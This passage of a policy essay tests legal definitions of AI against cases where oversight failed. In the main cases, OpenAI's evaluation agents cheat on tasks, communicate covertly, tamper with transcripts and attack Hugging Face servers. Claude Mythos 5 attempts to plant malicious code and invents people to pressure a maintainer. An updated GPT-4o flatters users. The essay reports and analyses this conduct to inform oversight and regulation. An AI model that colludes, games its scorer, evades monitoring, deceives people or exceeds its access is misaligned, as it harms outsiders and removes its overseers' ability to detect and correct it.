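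Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining, meant to give overseers time, would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. During this training, Anthropic's models practise tasks in thousands of environments, and the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. He estimated how the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on Epoch AI's capability index depended on their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, and one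 good reason for doubt is that companies under a cap would put more effort into everything it didn't restrict.

### Comparing one company's loss with another's

A common limit also requires a common scale, but each company measures loss on its own private code. Loss is lower on easy code than on difficult code, so a loss of 0.70 at one company may mean something different at another.

How a company splits text into tokens also affects its model's loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 210. The first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 300 tokens, giving a loss of 0.70 per token. The second splits it into 350, giving 0.60. The second model looks much closer to the limit, although it predicts the text no better. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's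 models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so directly comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit.

This part is easy to correct. Dividing the total by the number of characters gives 0.21 for both models, and OpenAI staff replied that they could make such an adjustment. The private test data is a harder problem. An outside body could write new texts, keep them secret and test every company's model on them. Ivanov did something comparable on a small scale, using texts newer than the training data of all 19 models. The companies would have to give the outside body access to their models straight after pretraining, and they usually keep those versions private.

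Somebody also has to decide when developers have reached the milestone. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. If he is right, a company that wants to continue will be tempted to accept weak evidence. The Rupture Brief notes that Pachocki's November essay did not provide for outside checks, whereas Kaplan's reply discussed evaluators who work inside the companies. In September, though, Pachocki had called for "widely mandated safety bars", enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

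Kaplan would keep loss as a measure but also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is closest to what overseers need to know, since a model that can evade its monitors undermines any milestone the developer has passed.

### Who is covered and what they must show

A law could combine these ideas by using capability or training compute to determine which developers it covers, and requiring those developers to show that they can predict what their AI systems will decide.

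The best argument for making predictability a legal requirement is that the developer then bears the burden of proof and has to forecast what its model will decide. If unpredictability defined the law's scope instead, a regulator would have to show that the developer could not predict its model, using evidence that the developer holds. Under a requirement, a company that has not tested its model fails to comply instead of escaping the law. If training compute set the scope, the company would also know from the start that the law applied to it.

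A duty can also be a matter of degree, whereas a system that narrowly misses a definition gets no oversight. If a developer narrowly fails a duty, the regulator can ask for more tests or allow a smaller release, much as a commander can use a less predictable weapon over a smaller area. There is plenty of experience with such duties outside AI law. According to the ICRC's 2019 paper, industry standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already require predictability, along with human supervision and limits on where the machine operates.

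But the existing rules don't support the first half of the proposal. None of them sets its scope by training compute or general capability. The weapons rules use autonomy, the FDA looks at medical purpose, and the EU directive covers nearly every product. Each approach suits the harm it addresses. Capability or compute may be the right criterion for catastrophes that only a powerful model could cause, but either would miss the pharmacy's small chatbot that gives dangerous dosage advice. To cover that chatbot, a legislature would do better to require a forecast from anyone who sells automated medical advice.

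Another objection is that frontier developers may be unable to meet the duty, because they can't promise what a general-purpose model will do in every situation. A strict requirement would therefore amount to a ban, and officials under pressure might lower the standard until everyone passed. One reply is that a developer can make up for a poor forecast by limiting what the model can do, as the Pentagon's directive does when it requires a weapon to stop. If a developer can neither forecast serious harm nor prevent it, delay may be the right result. People who think the main danger is falling behind a rival will disagree, and measuring predictability won't resolve that disagreement.

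Predictable systems can also cause terrible harm. The ICRC asked for a separate ban on weapons that target people because a machine that reliably kills whoever enters a street is predictable. A law that requires developers to predict what a system will do therefore also needs to limit the harm the system may cause.

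## Which definition matches the cases where oversight failed

People have lost control both of software whose every output a clerk could have calculated and of AI agents that did things nobody at their company had predicted. A good definition would have flagged most of these systems beforehand without flagging harmless ones.

### How to score a case

Scoring a case means answering two questions. The first is which part of oversight failed: knowing, judging or intervening. The second is whether each criterion, had it been law, would have flagged the system before the harm began, based only on what people knew or could have checked by then. Failing to flag a system whose oversight failed counts as a miss, and flagging one whose oversight held counts as a false alarm.

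Each criterion also needs a fixed version, or it would be easy to bend it to fit:

- Developer unpredictability flags a system if competent developers, after a reasonable effort, could neither have forecast the rate of the kind of harm that followed nor prevented it.
- Autonomy and inference flags whatever meets the EU's definition of an AI system.
- Training compute flags models above the EU's line of 10^25 operations.
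- Capability flags a system if tests had shown, or could not rule out, an ability that could cause a catastrophe, such as mounting serious computer attacks.
- Use flags systems that do a job legislators commonly regulate, such as deciding benefits or flying aircraft.
- Company flags anything built by a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI.

A flag only means that extra duties would have applied. Whether they would have prevented the harm is a separate question.

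### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found an unapproved way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

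METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already obtained the answers to their tasks by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had done it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

By the end of June, OpenAI had published what it expected of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. It said Sol fell short of "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber risk. In tests on two web browsers, Sol had found flaws but had not built a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI added that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model.

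OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, the day after the July message board appeared. In it, OpenAI forecast that Sol would go beyond its users' wishes more often than the previous model, though still rarely. In one example, Sol had used stored credentials without its user's permission. OpenAI had never seen Sol misbehave as part of a broader plan. The company had therefore partly foreseen the type of misconduct, but not its scale or organisation. The card did not cover the internal research model that led the attack.

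Outside evaluators were not in a much better position. On 26 June METR (2026) reported that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. It estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure robust. METR still found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the misconduct, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. It warned that, without deep access to the company's internal systems, nobody could confirm whether later models were learning to evade monitoring.

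By then OpenAI had seen signs of a more serious problem. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent had left a message for other agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and Axios reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

On 5 July the security team opened an incident, closed a known route and later rebuilt the affected service. OpenAI says the leaders responsible did not know the message board existed, and the evaluations resumed. The company detected the renewed activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

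Judging failed first, because the people who saw the warnings did not understand them. OpenAI then went 11 days without knowing what its agents were doing. The agents had also tampered with small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, which made the records less reliable. Once OpenAI knew about the runs, it was able to start stopping them.

### Claude Mythos 5 at the AI Security Institute

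Later that month AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks that it uses to test hacking skills, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the task's limits, spread over ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Those 17 came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

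In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but it also misbehaved in runs without that mistake.

AISI wrote afterwards that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity. Its test setup is better evidence of this, because testers who expected a model to deceive strangers would presumably have prevented it from contacting them. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had no system for monitoring the runs live. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

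The failure was in detecting the behaviour, which began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

Researchers at the institute later replayed the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other companies' models. Developers therefore can't predict such behaviour by asking a model what it thinks of it.

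AISI ran the test, but a definition based on developers' predictions depends on what Anthropic could have forecast. Anthropic's record suggests that it was not well informed either. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other times Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during evaluations. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

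### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it far too agreeable. OpenAI wrote a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

Before OpenAI released the update, the standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, and the company went ahead. One training change had rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like to hear that they are right.

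OpenAI had some evidence of the problem and misjudged it, but that doesn't mean the problem was unpredictable. The company's published rules already barred its models from flattering users, and researchers at Anthropic had published tests for flattery in 2023. A competent developer who ran such a test on the update would probably have seen the change.

### Robodebt, Horizon and the 737 MAX

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid benefits. It took a person's income for the year from tax records, divided it evenly among the 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The scheme would average her income to A$1,000 a fortnight and treat her as having hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported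 earning nothing.

Anyone could have predicted this by hand. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, according to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government claimed unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people. Officials misjudged what the calculation meant, or ignored what they had been told. They also removed most of the human checking and left recipients to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips that were years old, so correction failed as well.

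The Post Office's Horizon system, which Fujitsu supplied, kept the accounts of British post office branches from 1999. It sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office treated them as theft or false accounting, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

Horizon's developers could not have listed its bugs in advance, or they would have fixed them, but they knew it had some. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and a 2019 High Court judgment described one bug that persisted from 2000 to 2006. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, published in 2025, found that senior staff knew or should have known the system could make mistakes. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". It failed to judge whether the data was right, and subpostmasters who disputed a shortfall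 had little means of correcting it.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty readings set the program off repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

MCAS did what its engineers had specified, but Boeing misjudged how pilots would respond. It assumed they would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. But in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to the 2020 report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew of the first aircraft did not know what was causing the problem. The second crew knew about MCAS but could not regain control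 in time.

### Move 37

AlphaGo made a surprising move without any failure of oversight. In the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, professional commentators at first suspected that its 37th move was a mistake. The program estimated that a human player would choose that move about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won the game.

Two games later Lee played an equally unexpected move, and AlphaGo responded badly and lost the game. AlphaGo had now produced both a surprising success and a surprising error, and neither harmed anyone. Its developers could watch every move, and the worst possible outcome was a lost match.

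### The results

Each cell under a criterion gives the most likely answer to whether it would have flagged the system beforehand.

| Case | Part of oversight that failed | Developer unpredictability | Autonomy and inference | Compute (10^25) | Capability | Use | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Judging, then knowing | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mythos 5 test | Knowing | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | Yes |
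| GPT-4o update | Judging | Probably not | Yes | Probably | No | No | Yes |
| Robodebt | Judging and correcting | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Horizon | Judging and correcting | Probably not | No | No | No | Probably not | No |
| 737 MAX | Knowing and intervening | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo | None | No | Yes | No | No | No | Unclear |
| **Misses, out of 6** | | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
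| **False alarms, out of 1** | | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |

Several of these answers are disputable, especially those for developer unpredictability. California argues in its lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, and by 5 July OpenAI's staff had collectively seen enough to expect more trouble of some kind. But a flag is still justified because neither OpenAI nor METR had any good basis for forecasting how often agents would attack outsiders, and the attempt to prevent such attacks failed.

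A rehearsal with simulated strangers for the model to deceive would probably have revealed the problem with Mythos 5. If the model misbehaves in about 21 percent of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 20 runs is 0.79^20, or about 1 percent. But somebody would have had to think of simulating those strangers, and AISI had never seen a model target real people in this way. Flattery was different because OpenAI had already named it and forbidden it.

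A looser test would be based on what developers actually predicted instead of what competent developers could have predicted. It would flag both GPT-4o and Horizon, cutting the misses from four to two, but it would also flag any program with an undiscovered bug, and nearly all programs have one. An even cruder test, based on whether developers could predict individual decisions, would also wrongly flag AlphaGo.

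The EU's definition covers all three advanced systems, but the AI Act exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market. OpenAI's internal model might have met the definition and still been exempt. AlphaGo counts as a false alarm because the definition covers it, though the Act would impose no requirements on a program that plays Go.

None of the companies has published the training compute for these models, so the answers for compute-based definitions are guesses. Outside estimates put GPT-4o between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If they are right, it was below California's higher threshold. Mythos 5 may have been too, since Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that threshold.

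Whether a capability-based definition covers the Hugging Face attack depends on where the law sets its threshold. OpenAI rated Sol "High" for cybersecurity but not "Critical", so a law that used the top level would have excluded Sol based on an assessment that it could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets. Mythos 5 is an easier case because AISI was testing its hacking skills without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

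Defining AI by its use is the only approach that covers any of the older software. The 737 MAX counts only technically, because aviation law already covered the aircraft and the regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing. A use-based definition misses Horizon because it was bookkeeping software, and nobody had officially made it a tool for deciding whom to prosecute. A list of regulated uses that included chatbots, as Colorado's laws will from January 2027, would also have covered GPT-4o.

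For AlphaGo, the company answer depends on how much of Google's research spending in 2015 counts as advanced AI.

The inference, compute and company definitions classify all six failures the same way. The three advanced systems were all large models from wealthy companies, so we can't tell from these cases which of the three properties matters. Adding a list of uses to any of these definitions would leave only Horizon uncovered, whereas the developer unpredictability definition covers no failure that the three miss.

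### "Nobody could have known"

People can easily call a failure unpredicted afterward. A company may want to avoid blame, and investigators may misremember what they expected. If so, the answers for developer unpredictability reflect what people found convenient to say.

People also tend to remember events as more predictable than they were. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended, with a different ending for each group. People rated the ending they had heard as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not heard it. This tendency, called hindsight bias, makes critics too ready to say that an accident was obvious, while companies are too ready to deny it out of self-interest.

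The remedy is to rely on documents and decisions that date from before the harm. The best such evidence in the set shows that people could have predicted a failure. Australia had legal advice from 2014, Boeing had a simulator test from 2012, and Fujitsu had its error log, none of which depends on anyone's memory.

There is less evidence of surprise. For the Hugging Face attack, it consists of OpenAI's published assessment of Sol and the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue, which staff would be unlikely to have made if they had expected a large attack. For Mythos 5, the evidence is the design of AISI's test. For GPT-4o, it is mainly an account that OpenAI wrote after the public complaints, which is another reason not to count that case as unpredictable.

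In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra lists five things she got wrong about the attack before she helped investigate it. For example, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and were trying to steal answers. The list is weak evidence of what OpenAI's developers could have forecast in June, because she wrote it after learning the truth and her guesses were about an attack that had already happened.

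OpenAI's investigation shows how hindsight can change whether a model's decision seems predictable. When the company reviewed its training records, it found that attempts to tamper with the systems around a task had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that agents had sometimes earned rewards for these attempts. But OpenAI had first used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring software, so in June its developers had the records without the improved software.

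### What a fair sample would record

Seven cases chosen because they are famous cannot show how often each criterion would be wrong. Six are failures and one is a success, whereas nearly all systems cause no serious harm. One success is too few to estimate how often a criterion would raise a false alarm. The EU's definition would also flag millions of spam filters and translation programs, which a larger sample would show.

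Famous cases also had to be discovered, which took years of complaints and litigation for Robodebt and Horizon. A less noticeable failure, such as GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, might never be reported in the news, where databases get most of their incidents. If unpredictable systems fail in ways that are harder to notice, a sample of known failures will understate how much unpredictability matters.

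The choice of database can determine which definition appears to fit best. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, includes both Robodebt and the 737 MAX crashes, although neither system meets the EU's definition of AI. If a database included only systems that met that definition, every failure in it would match. To compare the definitions fairly, researchers have to sample failures of automated systems in general and then apply each definition.

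For each incident, a researcher would need:

- any forecast that the developer made beforehand, with its date, and the tests behind it
- the facts that each criterion depends on, including how the developers built the system, its training compute, its tested abilities, its use and the developer's spending
- who was responsible for oversight, when each warning reached them and what they did about it
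- the same information about similar systems that caused no harm

METR wants investigations of AI incidents to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the behaviour appeared suddenly or unexpectedly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, will reveal little about whether the behaviour was unexpected unless the developer had written down what it expected.

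Comparison data on harmless systems is the hardest to collect. Anthropic came closest when it searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents like the four it already knew about. Software picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other incidents as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate, because most of those transcripts probably came from agents with no route to the internet. A useful rate would count only the runs in which an agent could have reached an outside system. An earlier search tried to cover just those runs, about 141,000, but missed one of the four incidents because Anthropic did not know that some of its other test runs had been online.
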